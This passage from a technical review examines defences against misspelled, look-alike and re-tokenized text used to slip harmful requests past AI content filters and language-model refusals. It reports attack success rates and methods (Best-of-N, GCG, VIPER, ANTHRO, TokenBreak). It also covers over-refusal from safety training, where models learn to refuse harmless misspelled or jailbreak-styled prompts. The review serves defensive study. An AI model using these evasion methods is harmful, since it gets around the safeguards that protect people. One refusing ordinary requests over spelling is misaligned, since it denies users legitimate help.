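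These are rates per attempt, so they can't be compared with the 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a rate per request. The formula for repeated attempts gives an upper limit on the rate per request. If every request had the average chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts would succeed on about 16% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 4% for Fable 5, and 1,000 attempts on about 82% and 33%. The true rates would be lower, perhaps much lower, if the successes came from a few easy requests. Finding out would require knowing how many different requests the 80 and 17 successes came from, or a new run of Best-of-N Jailbreaking on these models. In practice, a provider might notice thousands of similar requests and block the account.

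Even so, the per-attempt rates are far below the 4% to 17% that Zhang and colleagues measured on older open models. The attacks and requests differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the strongest models had become much harder to fool with fixed transformations by mid-2026. But improvements don't always carry over to the next release. A persuasive prompt worked in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1. The study gives no h4rm3l result for Fable 5.1.

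## Tests of cleaning text before it is judged

A service can restore altered text before a filter judges it, or it can block text that looks too unusual. Neither approach requires retraining the filter. How well they work depends mostly on the kind of change. Software can undo a look-alike letter with a lookup table, but it can only undo a misspelling by guessing what the writer meant.

### What the Unicode tools repair

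NFKC, one of four standard forms in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), replaces stylistic variants of a character with a common form. Full-width and bold mathematical letters become ordinary letters, and a superscript 5 becomes a plain 5. It doesn't convert look-alike letters such as Cyrillic а, because they are separate letters. It also leaves ASCII (the basic English letters, digits and punctuation) unchanged, so it can't correct misspellings written in those characters.

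Look-alike characters need a different tool. Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), comes with a list that gives many characters a "prototype" of similar shape. A program separates accents from their letters, deletes invisible characters and replaces the remaining characters with their prototypes. The result is the text's skeleton, and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons match. The full procedure first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen, which counters control characters that rearrange text.

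The table applies NFKC, removal of invisible characters and the confusable mapping to altered forms of "circle", one after another.

| Altered form | After NFKC | After removing invisible characters | After confusable mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ｃｉｒｃｌｅ (full-width letters) | circle | circle | circle |
| circle (with hidden characters inside) | no change | circle | circle |
| сirсlе (with three Cyrillic letters) | no change | no change | circle |
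| circ1e | no change | no change | circle |
| c1rcle | no change | no change | clrcle |
| círclé | no change | no change | accents remain |
| c i r c l e | no change | no change | no change |
| cricle, sirkle | no change | no change | no change |

The mapping matches characters by shape, so it turns every 1 into an l, which repairs "circ1e" but not "c1rcle". Removing accents takes a separate step. None of these tools changes spaces, swapped letters or phonetic spellings.

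The Unicode Consortium designed skeletons for comparing identifiers, such as user names and web addresses, and warns that they are not meant for display. The mapping that produces them also turns capital I into l, so a filter that uses skeletons must convert its word list as well. A trained classifier that reads skeletons would receive many strings that were not in its training data.

The order of the steps matters too. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a blog post by paultendo, lists the characters that the two tools convert differently. For example, NFKC turns the old long s (ſ) into s, while the confusables list turns it into f, so "teſt" becomes either "test" or "teft". Running NFKC first avoids the conflict. After that, paultendo keeps only 613 of the list's roughly 6,565 mappings and uses them to reject suspicious user names instead of rewriting them.

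### A trial of normalizers

Le and colleagues tested cleaning on two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, with three collections of toxic, hateful or bullying texts. They added the cleaning steps one at a time: removing accents, converting homoglyphs, and correcting spelling with NeuSpell. For texts that the classifier caught before the attack, the table gives the range of evasion rates across the three collections. The ANTHRO attack uses spellings mined from real users' posts.

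| Attack and classifier | No added cleaning | Accents removed | Homoglyphs also converted | Spelling also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, RoBERTa | 99–100% | 5–17% | 7–17% | 5–18% |
| DeepWordBug, RoBERTa | 38–52% | 43–59% | 1–6% | 1–2% |
| TextBugger, RoBERTa | 72–87% | 72–92% | 74–93% | 57–68% |
| ANTHRO, RoBERTa | 78–93% | 77–94% | 82–97% | 80–91% |
| VIPER, BERT | 1–13% | built in | 1–10% | 4–17% |
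| DeepWordBug, BERT | 50–68% | built in | 1–6% | 1–4% |
| TextBugger, BERT | 76–94% | built in | 78–85% | 64–73% |
| ANTHRO, BERT | 71–82% | built in | 73–77% | 60–65% |

Removing accents stopped nearly all VIPER attacks on RoBERTa. VIPER hardly worked on the BERT model tested even without this step, because that model removes accents by default. Converting homoglyphs to ordinary letters stopped nearly all DeepWordBug attacks, but only because Le and colleagues' version of DeepWordBug inserts homoglyphs. Gao and colleagues' original version used misspellings, so DeepWordBug's near-zero success rate in this test is not evidence that normalization stops misspellings.

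Misspelled text still evaded the classifiers most of the time after spelling correction. Averaged over both classifiers, correction lowered TextBugger's evasion rate by about 15 percentage points, to 66%, and ANTHRO's by 7.5 points, to 74%. ANTHRO evaded RoBERTa more often than BERT, probably in part because RoBERTa distinguishes capitals and this BERT model doesn't. Converting all text to lower case might therefore have made RoBERTa harder to evade.

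The trial was adaptive in one respect: TextBugger and ANTHRO chose their spellings by the classifier's output after cleaning. A corrector can therefore fix most spellings and still fail if the search finds one it misses. When Le and colleagues let one attack choose from both ANTHRO's and TextBugger's spellings, evasion averaged 83% on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa, with all three cleaning steps in place.

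The researchers picked normalizers to counter VIPER and DeepWordBug, and both attacks kept using the same kinds of characters. Their low success rates don't show how well the normalizers would handle look-alikes missing from the conversion table.

Le and colleagues also built a classifier that reads a code for each word's sound instead of its spelling. ANTHRO, which looks for spellings that sound alike, got only 2% to 15% of texts past it. But the combined attack could also use TextBugger's typos, many of which change a word's sound, and got 86% of toxic comments and 92% of bullying texts past the classifier.

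### Learned spelling correction

A corrector can also learn from damaged text. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a small neural network in front of a classifier that labelled film reviews positive or negative. The network receives each word's first letter, last letter and the letters between them, unordered, and uses these and the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change this input, so such swaps had no effect on the best version of the defence.

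The researchers compared several ways of handling words the network didn't recognize. The last three rows of the table show versions of their corrector.

| Correction | Words wrong after correction | Accuracy, no attack | One edit per review | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Leave unknown words as they are | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
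| Try a second, more general network | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace unknown words with "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The version that restored the most words was not the most robust. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = number of different outputs / number of altered versions tried

If 100 misspellings of a word all produce the same output, an attacker effectively has one attempt, even if that output is wrong. Sensitivity was about 30% when the corrector left unknown words alone and 11% when it replaced them with "a".

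This was a demanding adaptive test because, for one edit, the attack tried every permitted change on the defended classifier until one worked. 75% is therefore the worst case, but only for the permitted changes. The attack could swap, drop or add inner letters, or replace them with keyboard neighbours, in words of at least four letters. It couldn't use spaces, homoglyphs or phonetic respellings that change the first letter.

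Replacing unknown words with "a" also suits film reviews better than it would suit a toxicity filter. In a review, it removes the attacker's influence over one word and leaves the rest as evidence, but the unknown word in an abusive comment may be the insult itself, and deleting it would help the comment get past the filter. A filter would probably do better to flag text for closer inspection when it can't restore a word.

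### Reading the text as an image

Optical character recognition (OCR) avoids the need for a list of look-alikes. One program draws the text as it would appear on screen, and a second reads the picture back into ordinary characters. Invisible characters disappear, and a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin one produces the same picture as the Latin one.

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, attacked this defence with combining accents, which Unicode lets a writer attach to any letter. Their search program added up to five accents to a text, checked the whole system's output and kept the placements that did the most damage. With Microsoft's TrOCR in front of a toxicity classifier from IBM, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 31.8%. Two accents were enough to push accuracy below 50%, the level of random guessing.

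The 31.8% accuracy counts mistakes on both toxic and harmless texts, so it doesn't mean that 68% of the toxic texts got through. The OCR program evidently misread the accented letters instead of just dropping or copying the accents. In a survey of 200 people, at least 93% correctly judged each of six altered sentences that the system had misjudged, although the researchers had hand-picked short examples.

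Removing accents before drawing the picture should stop this attack, but it would also damage text in languages that need accents. Attackers could still look for other marks that make the OCR program misread text. Boucher and colleagues also attacked a translation model that reads pictures of text directly, and its quality score fell by more than half.

A less ambitious design turns each character into a separate picture. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (Liu, Jiang and Wu, 2020) describes a classifier trained on such pictures. It resisted look-alikes better than an ordinary character-based classifier and did as well on clean text, but look-alikes still lowered its accuracy. The researchers didn't test it against an attacker who searches for look-alikes that defeat it.

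### Adding a second tokenizer

Schulz and colleagues measured how well adding a Unigram tokenizer protected other classifiers from TokenBreak, their one-letter attack. A program converted the Unigram tokenizer's output into tokens in each classifier's vocabulary.

| Classifier | Evasion before | Evasion with the added tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, BPE | 2.1% | 0% |
| Spam, BPE | 4.3% | 4.1% |
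| Toxicity, BPE | 25.3% | 18.9% |
| Prompt injection, WordPiece | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Spam, WordPiece | 78.9% | 29.7% |
| Toxicity, WordPiece | 76.1% | 22.9% |

The average fell from 33.1% to 12.6%, but more than four fifths of that improvement came from the WordPiece classifiers for spam and toxicity. Schulz and colleagues don't say whether their program searched for new edits with the defence in place, so the remaining rates may understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve. They also don't report false alarms, although the defence changes the tokens of ordinary text too and could affect verdicts on harmless messages.

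### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that adds random errors to a prompt instead of cleaning it. The method is designed to stop gibberish suffixes, which are strings of characters that an automated search adds to a harmful request to make a model comply. These suffixes often stop working when a few of their characters change. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a small share of the characters in each and collects the model's answers. A judge labels each answer as harmful or not, and the user receives an answer with the majority label.

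If α is the chance that a single altered copy does not draw a harmful answer, and N is the number of copies, the chance that the defence holds is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies and an α of 0.8, the defence stops the attack 99.4% of the time. With an α of 0.3, it does so 15% of the time, which is worse than a single altered copy without a vote. Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely, so it helps against attacks that usually fail when the text is altered but weakens the defence against attacks that usually still work.

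Small changes to the text easily broke the gibberish suffixes. With more than six altered copies of each prompt, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG, a well-known method for finding such suffixes, from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. A readable misspelling would probably survive these changes better because it doesn't depend on an exact string, but Robey and colleagues didn't test misspelled requests. The closest attack they tested was PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

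Prompts found by Best-of-N Jailbreaking may be an exception, since they worked again only 29% of the time on average. If every prompt had that rate, a prompt would succeed in at least six of ten answers only about 4% of the time. However, an attacker could keep searching for one that works more reliably.

The researchers attacked their own defence. SmoothLLM's random edits prevent GCG from searching against it directly, so they ran the search on a stand-in that smooths tokens instead of characters, then tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is some evidence that SmoothLLM is robust against gibberish, but a weak attack on the stand-in would give the same result, and an attacker using readable text wouldn't need the stand-in.

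SmoothLLM also takes more computation, because the model must answer each damaged copy of a request, and the damage makes ordinary answers worse. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%.

Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids most of this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote comes out as harmless. Taken literally, that rule would undo the defence, because a fragile attack fails on the altered copies, the vote comes out as harmless, and the model then answers the original prompt, on which the attack works. This makes it hard to see why the variant protected as well as they report.

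### Rewriting by a language model

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that random character changes reduce ordinary performance too much for the protection they give. It instead proposes changes that keep the meaning, again followed by a vote. This could help with misspelled text, because a model that rewrites a request in its own words will usually spell them normally.

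There is indirect evidence that models can repair altered text. Qwen3-30B solved far more damaged mathematics problems when told to clean up the text first. But the models in Fillies and colleagues' experiment restored misspelled words inconsistently and rarely recovered code words. A model that rewrites an attacker's text might also follow an instruction planted in it, refuse to rewrite it, or tone down the words that a filter should catch. Asking the model to correct only the spelling would reduce the last risk, but it would also leave more of the attacker's wording in place.

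A useful test would count the harmful requests that the filter catches only after rewriting, those that rewriting makes look harmless, and the harmless requests whose meaning rewriting changes. It should also let the attacker try different spellings against the rewriter, as in Le and colleagues' trial.

### Blocking unusual text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

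perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A filter can block any text whose perplexity is above a set limit. This works well on gibberish suffixes, and Robey and colleagues found it stopped nearly all of those generated by GCG.

It failed on the phonetically respelled mix of Hindi and English that Aswal and Jaiswal tested. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older model trained mostly on English.

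| Version of the prompts | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 57.3 | 73.7 |
| Rewritten in plain English | 23.4 | 26.0 |
| Hindi-English mix with respelling | 419.8 | 440.2 |

Perplexity measures how unusual a text is. A perplexity limit of 200 would probably have blocked most of the respelled prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the harmless ones scored slightly higher. Gibberish suffixes are easier to block because people have little reason to write anything like them.

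The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the researchers respelled the harmful prompts by hand but used a fine-tuned model to convert the harmless ones. The scores also don't separate the effect of respelling from that of Hindi, which GPT-2 would score high in any spelling. A model trained on more Hindi might give both groups lower scores, but there is no obvious reason it would score the two groups differently. The filter failed even though no one had adapted the prompts to evade it.

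### What cleaning costs

Cleaning text mostly harms writers who need the characters it removes. Persian uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep two letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a word that means "a letter" with this character and "names of" without it. A Malayalam word for "eyewitness" needs the same character, and the usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs a related one. The Unicode standard therefore describes where identifiers may keep these characters, and a text filter could use similar rules instead of deleting them everywhere.

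Removing accents turns the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already). The confusable mapping turns the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English-looking "cop". A filter can avoid much of this damage by converting Cyrillic letters only in words that also contain Latin ones, but it would then miss words made entirely of look-alikes, such as the Unicode Consortium's example of "scope" spelled in Cyrillic.

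NFKC can change the meaning of mathematics by turning 2⁹ into 29. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text, and its FAQ recommends it mainly for restricted uses such as identifiers, because the conversion loses information. Most program code is plain ASCII, which NFKC doesn't change. Converting code to skeletons does much more damage, since variables named I1 and l1 would both become "ll". A spelling corrector could also change variable names that the programmer chose deliberately.

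Spelling correction can also remove correctly spelled names. Pruthi and colleagues used their corrector in a test of whether two sentences meant the same thing. Replacing unknown words with "a" lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% because it removed some of these names, while leaving unknown words alone did not lower accuracy. Against two edits, the two versions reached 82.5% and 81.5% respectively, a difference of two sentence pairs out of 200.

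The main danger for second-language writers is that a filter treats their ordinary spelling as a sign of bad intent. Text that spells "design" as "dezain", or mixes Hindi with English, will often exceed a perplexity limit set on standard English. An English spelling corrector may also change Hindi words into unrelated English ones. None of these trials measured how often cleaning led a filter to block harmless messages from such writers, so that rate remains largely unknown.

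### Giving the filter and the model the same text

If a system avoids these drawbacks by cleaning only the filter's copy, the filter judges a different text from the one the model receives. If someone hides an instruction in invisible characters at the end of a harmless question, for example, cleaning deletes the instruction, the filter passes the question, and the model receives both. Similarly, a corrector that replaces an unknown word with "a" may hide from the filter a word that the model can read.

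If the model receives the cleaned text, the hidden instruction never reaches it. On a social network, people read the text instead of a model, so the platform would have to publish the cleaned version or ask the author to change the original. Even when the filter and the model receive the same characters, they may split them into different tokens and interpret the text differently, a weakness TokenBreak exploits.

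One reasonable compromise is for the service to remove only the invisible characters that the language doesn't need, then give the result to both the filter and the model. The filter would also judge a second, more heavily cleaned copy, with accents removed, homoglyphs converted and spelling corrected, and block the request if either version looked harmful. The second copy could never make the filter pass something it would otherwise have caught, and mistakes in it would not change what the model reads. Those mistakes could still cause false alarms, so the service would need to test the second check on harmless text in all the languages its users write.

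## Tests of training on altered text

Instead of cleaning the text, developers can change the filter or model through adversarial training, which adds examples of the expected attack to the training data. A classifier only has to learn to label altered text correctly, but a chatbot has to learn to refuse harmful requests in altered spelling while still answering harmless ones from people who type badly.

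### Classifiers that learn look-alikes

Eger and colleagues, who created the look-alike attack VIPER, also tested defences against it. For adversarial training, they ran VIPER on the training texts with a 20% chance of replacing each character. They chose look-alikes for training by comparing pictures of characters, and look-alikes for the main test by using the characters' Unicode names. For a typical letter, the two lists of 20 substitutes had only four or five characters in common, so most replacements in the test were new to the model.

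Their second defence changed how the model represents characters. A neural network normally starts with random numbers for each character and adjusts them during training. Even after a network had trained on a billion words, the characters it gave similar numbers rarely looked alike. Eger and colleagues instead drew each character on a 24-by-24 grid and used the brightness of the 576 points as its numbers, so é starts with numbers close to those for e.

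With half of all characters replaced, adversarial training recovered 12% of the clean-text score in labelling parts of speech and 17% in dividing sentences into phrases. The visual representations alone slightly lowered scores on both tasks, but combining the two defences recovered about 20% in labelling parts of speech. Training on random replacements also helped, though less, so part of the benefit probably comes from learning not to rely on any single character. No defence fully restored the clean-text score. With 90% of characters replaced, the combined defence scored less than 60% of the clean result in dividing sentences into phrases.

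The combined defence beat a simple cleaning rule on every task except toxic comments. The rule replaces each unusual character with the ordinary one it most resembles. Eger and colleagues print two comments that show how uneven the results can be. Each comment's score is the sum of the classifier's probabilities for six kinds of toxicity, and a perfect classifier would give both comments a 4.

| Comment | No defence | Adversarial training | Visual representations | Both | Cleaning rule |
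|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, unaltered | 3.29 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| First, with accents | 0.11 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 2.05 | 3.57 |
| First, with look-alikes | 0.82 | 1.18 | 3.36 | 3.16 | 1.69 |
| Second, unaltered | 3.26 | 3.68 | 2.81 | 2.14 | 3.79 |
| Second, with look-alikes | 0.48 | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.78 | 0.40 |

The cleaning rule completely undid the accents but often failed on the more varied look-alikes, which the combined defence handled better. The combined defence also lowered the unaltered second comment's score from 3.26 to 2.14. Two comments are too few to tell how often that happens, but a defence needs testing on clean text too, since a classifier's scores can fall less under attack simply because they started lower.

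### Classifiers that learn human spellings

Le and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on spelling variants that people had used in 34 million news comments, which were separate from the texts behind their ANTHRO attack. They added one altered example for each ordinary one. They then used ANTHRO, and a combined attack that adds TextBugger's artificial typos, to search for spellings that would evade the new classifier. The table gives evasion rates among texts that each classifier caught before the attack.

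| Classifier | ANTHRO, toxic | ANTHRO, hateful | ANTHRO, bullying | Combined, toxic | Combined, bullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 72% | 82% | 71% | 82% | 88% |
| BERT with three cleaning steps | 65% | 64% | 60% | 85% | 84% |
| BERT trained on human spellings | 41% | 30% | 35% | 72% | 67% |

Against ANTHRO, training cut average evasion from 75% to 35%, while cleaning cut it only to 63%. The classifier had probably seen many of the attack's spellings in training, since more than half of ANTHRO's variants of offensive words also occur in news comments. Training still beat cleaning against the combined attack, but it did much worse than against ANTHRO. The combined attack used artificial typos that were not in the classifier's training data. ProtectAI's second injection detector let through far fewer altered texts than its first, possibly because it was trained on broader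 data.

The trained classifier also did well when the altered spellings were random and not chosen by an attack. The test used 200 toxic comments with random human spellings, which had gradually lowered Perspective's score. The trained BERT's score stayed almost constant, and it beat Perspective by 3% to 14%, although Perspective had done better than an ordinary BERT.

These figures come only from offensive texts, so they can't rule out that training made the classifier more likely to flag any oddly spelled text, a tendency Llama Guard 4 also seemed to have. Eger and colleagues' main measure for toxicity, AUC, avoids this problem because it compares the scores of toxic and harmless comments.

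### Training language models to refuse altered requests

Li and colleagues, who linked lost refusals to the breaking up of safety-relevant words, tried to repair five families of open models by training them on fragmented prompts. They trained 55 versions using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a prompt and the answer it should give. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows it two answers to the same prompt, a preferred one *w* and a rejected one *l*, and minimizes

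loss = −ln σ(β[ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. To teach refusal, *w* would be a refusal and *l* a harmful answer.

No DPO setting reliably stopped the attack. Li and colleagues required a repair to still work with a different random seed and a different prompt pool. No repair met this requirement on the three families where they could rule out pool size as an explanation. The requirement is sensible with so many trained versions, because if each of 55 had a 5% chance of looking repaired by luck, at least one would look repaired 94% of the time.

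One possible reason for the failure is that the DPO formula rewards a wider gap between the refusal and the rejected answer. The loss can therefore fall when the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the refusal doesn't become more likely. The model may then produce a different harmful answer. It is uncertain whether this happened in these experiments.

SFT stopped the attack on three of the five model families, but it also made those models refuse harmless prompts more often. Li and colleagues call this "global collapse" and distinguish it from "selective repair", in which refusals increase only for harmful requests.

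#### Telling repair from over-refusal

The attack success rate doesn't show whether a model has learned to recognize harmful requests in altered text or to refuse altered text in general. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 altered harmful requests and 5 of 100 altered harmless ones. After training, one version refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 7 of the harmless ones, while another refuses 95 and 80. Both versions have an attack success rate of 5% or less, but the second would refuse most harmless requests that contain misspellings.

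Li and colleagues propose Conv-Benign, a paired test meant to show whether refusals have risen only for harmful requests or for all requests. They present it as a candidate rather than an established measure. For altered spelling, the most demanding pairs would apply the same changes to harmful and harmless requests. If the harmless requests were in standard spelling, the test would not detect a model that had learned to refuse anything misspelled.

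Safety training can also cause over-refusal when spelling plays no part. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, 2026) trained two Llama 3 models on the prompts that most often drew harmful answers from them, paired with safe answers the models had produced themselves. The basic version of the method cut the jailbreak success rate from 11.5% on one model and 20.1% on the other to between 1% and 3%. But refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. The models had evidently learned to refuse prompts because of their style, and a model trained only on harmful examples of misspelling could easily learn to refuse prompts because they are misspelled.

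#### The limits of light fine-tuning

Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training recipe they used, LoRA with rank 16. LoRA leaves the original weights of a model alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and columns, the corrected version is

W + BA

where *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. This is cheap, but it restricts how the model can change. A general increase in refusals may need only a small correction, whereas recognizing the many ways to break up a harmful word may need a larger one. Full fine-tuning, or safety training with altered text from the start, might therefore work better.

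Some evidence suggests that LoRA can teach a model to cope with fragmentation. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, with the questions' tokens randomly split. With enough splitting in training, the model's accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions. That task has a single right answer and involves no refusal, so the result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. But it makes it less likely that the small size of a LoRA correction fully explains their failure.

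### Giving the same output for both spellings

Aswal and Jaiswal trained Llama 3 8B to treat a respelled prompt as it already treated the English version, without showing it any labelled refusals. They froze the network up to layer 17, where their probes had found the two versions still represented alike, and trained layers 18 to 32. The training minimized the sum of two quantities. One was the difference in direction between the model's average internal activity on the two versions. The other was the difference between its output probabilities, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

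KL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of output x for the English prompt, and q(x) is its probability for the respelled prompt. Suppose the model refuses an English request 90% of the time and its respelled version 30% of the time. If refusing and answering are the only outcomes, the divergence is about 0.79, and it falls to zero when the rates match. The same formula also penalizes over-refusal. If the model refuses a harmless English request 1% of the time and its respelled version 80% of the time, the divergence is about 1.5. Including harmless pairs in the training set should therefore discourage global collapse.

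After training, the attack success rate on 521 automatically respelled prompts fell from 46% to 22%. In the later layers, the accuracy of the English-trained probes rose from about 50% to between 90% and 99%, so the internal representations recovered more fully than the refusals did. Some of the prompts that still succeeded might also succeed in plain English, since training the model to match its English answers can't make it safer than it is in English. However, only 6% of the earlier hand-written prompts succeeded against Llama in plain English.

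The relevance score fell from 0.94 before training to 0.91 after, so the model still understood most of the requests it answered. But the score excludes refusals, so a model that had begun to refuse every harmless message in mixed Hindi and English could have the same score.

Google researchers have tried a similar approach on larger models, but for jailbreaks that wrap a request in role-play or other text. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to treat the wrapped request like the plain one, either by matching its answer or by matching its internal activity. Both reduced jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and matching the answer worked better. The researchers chose among trained versions partly by how often each still answered harmless requests, which guards against selecting a model that refuses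 everything.

Irpan and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on two prompts token by token, and only over the ending the prompts shared. This method is hard to apply to altered spelling because a respelled word often has a different number of tokens, so the positions no longer correspond. Aswal and Jaiswal avoided the problem by averaging the activity over the whole prompt.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies the same principle with only 100 training pairs, each a direct harmful request and a rewritten version of it. It tests on 100 different requests to check whether the training carries over to new topics. Both sets use the same kind of rewriting, so the test gives little evidence of how well the training would carry over to other kinds, such as misspelling.

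#### Do the two repairs conflict?

| | Li and colleagues | Aswal and Jaiswal |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five families, 4 to 8 billion parameters | Llama 3 8B |
| Altered text | Prompts with safety-relevant words broken up | Hindi-English mix with phonetic respelling |
| Training goal | Refuse, or prefer refusal | Match the output for plain English |
| Part trained | Small LoRA corrections | Layers 18 to 32 |
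| Effect on attacks | No stable repair with DPO; SFT stopped them in three families | Success fell from 46% to 22% |
| Effect on harmless prompts | More refusals where SFT worked | Not captured by the relevance score |

The results don't conflict, because the two studies judge training by different standards. Aswal and Jaiswal halved the attack success rate on one model, which would not count as closing the gap in the other study. SFT repaired three families, which would look like a strong result if attack success were the only measure.

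Output equivalence may still be the better method. It trains the model to keep answering harmless requests, and it probably changes far more of the network. If Aswal and Jaiswal trained every weight in those 15 layers, they adjusted about 3.3 billion weights, compared with about 42 million for rank-16 LoRA on all the weight matrices of the same model's layers. The training requires more computing resources and matched pairs of prompts, but neither repair slows down the finished model, unlike defences that answer several altered copies of each request. Testing both repairs on the same models, with harmful and harmless prompts in the same altered spellings, would show which is better.

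### Changing how the model reads

Training on misspelled prompts can cover only some of the possible spellings. Several researchers have instead changed the tokens so that unusual spellings affect the model less.

#### Varied tokens during training

Models are normally trained with each word split in only one way. Steger and colleagues randomly split tokens into smaller ones during training, so that "revolution" might become "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". Without such training, random splits lowered the accuracy of their 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%. Varying the splits only in pretraining gave mild protection to a very small model, while also varying them in fine-tuning helped much more. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models become able to respond fluently to oddly split text during supervised fine-tuning.

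Even putting split examples in the prompt helped a little. Steger and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved questions before each test question about letters. Heavily splitting the test question's tokens lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 72.3% when the examples had normal tokens, and from 86.4% to 80.7% when the examples were split too. The benefit was smaller on general-knowledge questions.

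How the text was split during training also mattered. The original method favoured some splits and could never produce others. Models trained with it coped well with random splits, but a search for the most damaging split hurt them more than it hurt models trained on an even sample of splits. Steger and colleagues adapted this search from one that Geh and colleagues had used to weaken refusal, but they searched for splits that caused wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Repeating Geh and colleagues' attack on a model trained with varied tokens would directly test whether this training makes refusal more robust.

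#### Removing rarely used tokens

Byte-pair encoding keeps the short tokens it has merged into longer ones, even if they hardly ever appear alone afterwards. A typo can make one of these leftover tokens appear, though it was rare in the model's training. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens that are mostly merged into longer ones and have few different neighbours. These made up between 4% and 10% of the English vocabulary in six widely used tokenizers. Without retraining the model, LiteToken splits these tokens and recombines the pieces, so that "cor" and "ruptions" become "corruption" and "s".

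Sun and colleagues tested this on 10,000 questions with misspellings or odd punctuation that they had chosen to trigger the leftover tokens.

| Model | Score on altered questions | Drop from clean questions | Clean score (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.66 | 1.78 | 81.44 |
| Qwen3-8B with LiteToken | 80.16 | 0.82 | 80.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.12 | 0.98 | 84.10 |
| Qwen3-32B with LiteToken | 83.30 | 0.29 | 83.59 |

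The drop in score from clean to altered questions shrank by more than half, but much of that reduction came from a slightly lower score on clean questions. Scores on altered questions rose by only 0.5 and 0.18 points, although those questions targeted the weakness that LiteToken removes. Sun and colleagues suggest that rare tokens also make jailbreaks easier, but they didn't test LiteToken against jailbreaks. Most misspellings break a word into common pieces, which LiteToken leaves in place.

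#### Characters and bytes

A more thorough change is to have the model read characters or bytes. Tao and colleagues trained four small language models in the same way to judge whether sentences had similar meanings, then randomly altered characters at a rate of 10%. The character-based model kept 70% of its performance on unaltered text, while the three that used larger tokens kept 49% to 55%. All four kept 85% to 90% when words were missing, so the character-based model's advantage seems specific to spelling. Altıntaş and colleagues similarly found that typos tended to do more harm to ordinary tokenizers that keep whole words together than to those that use smaller pieces.

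The advantage also appears in a larger language model. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) presents a model that works on bytes. In a test of common-sense sentence completion with altered text, it scored 8 points higher on average than a token-based model trained on the same data. It also beat Llama 3.1, which was trained on much more data.

These are gains in accuracy, and better reading could make refusal either stronger or weaker. If an altered word produces nearly the same internal activity as the original, a refusal learned on the original is more likely to carry over. But some of the smaller models in earlier experiments gave few harmful answers to heavily altered text mainly because they misread it, and a model that reads such text better would lose that protection. A byte-based model could still learn to refuse only requests in standard spelling if its safety training contained no altered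 text.

The case for reading text by character or byte is simpler for filters than for models that answer requests, because a filter that recognizes an altered word doesn't then carry out the request. Such a filter would be slower, though, because it would process longer sequences.

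## Reports from deployed AI systems

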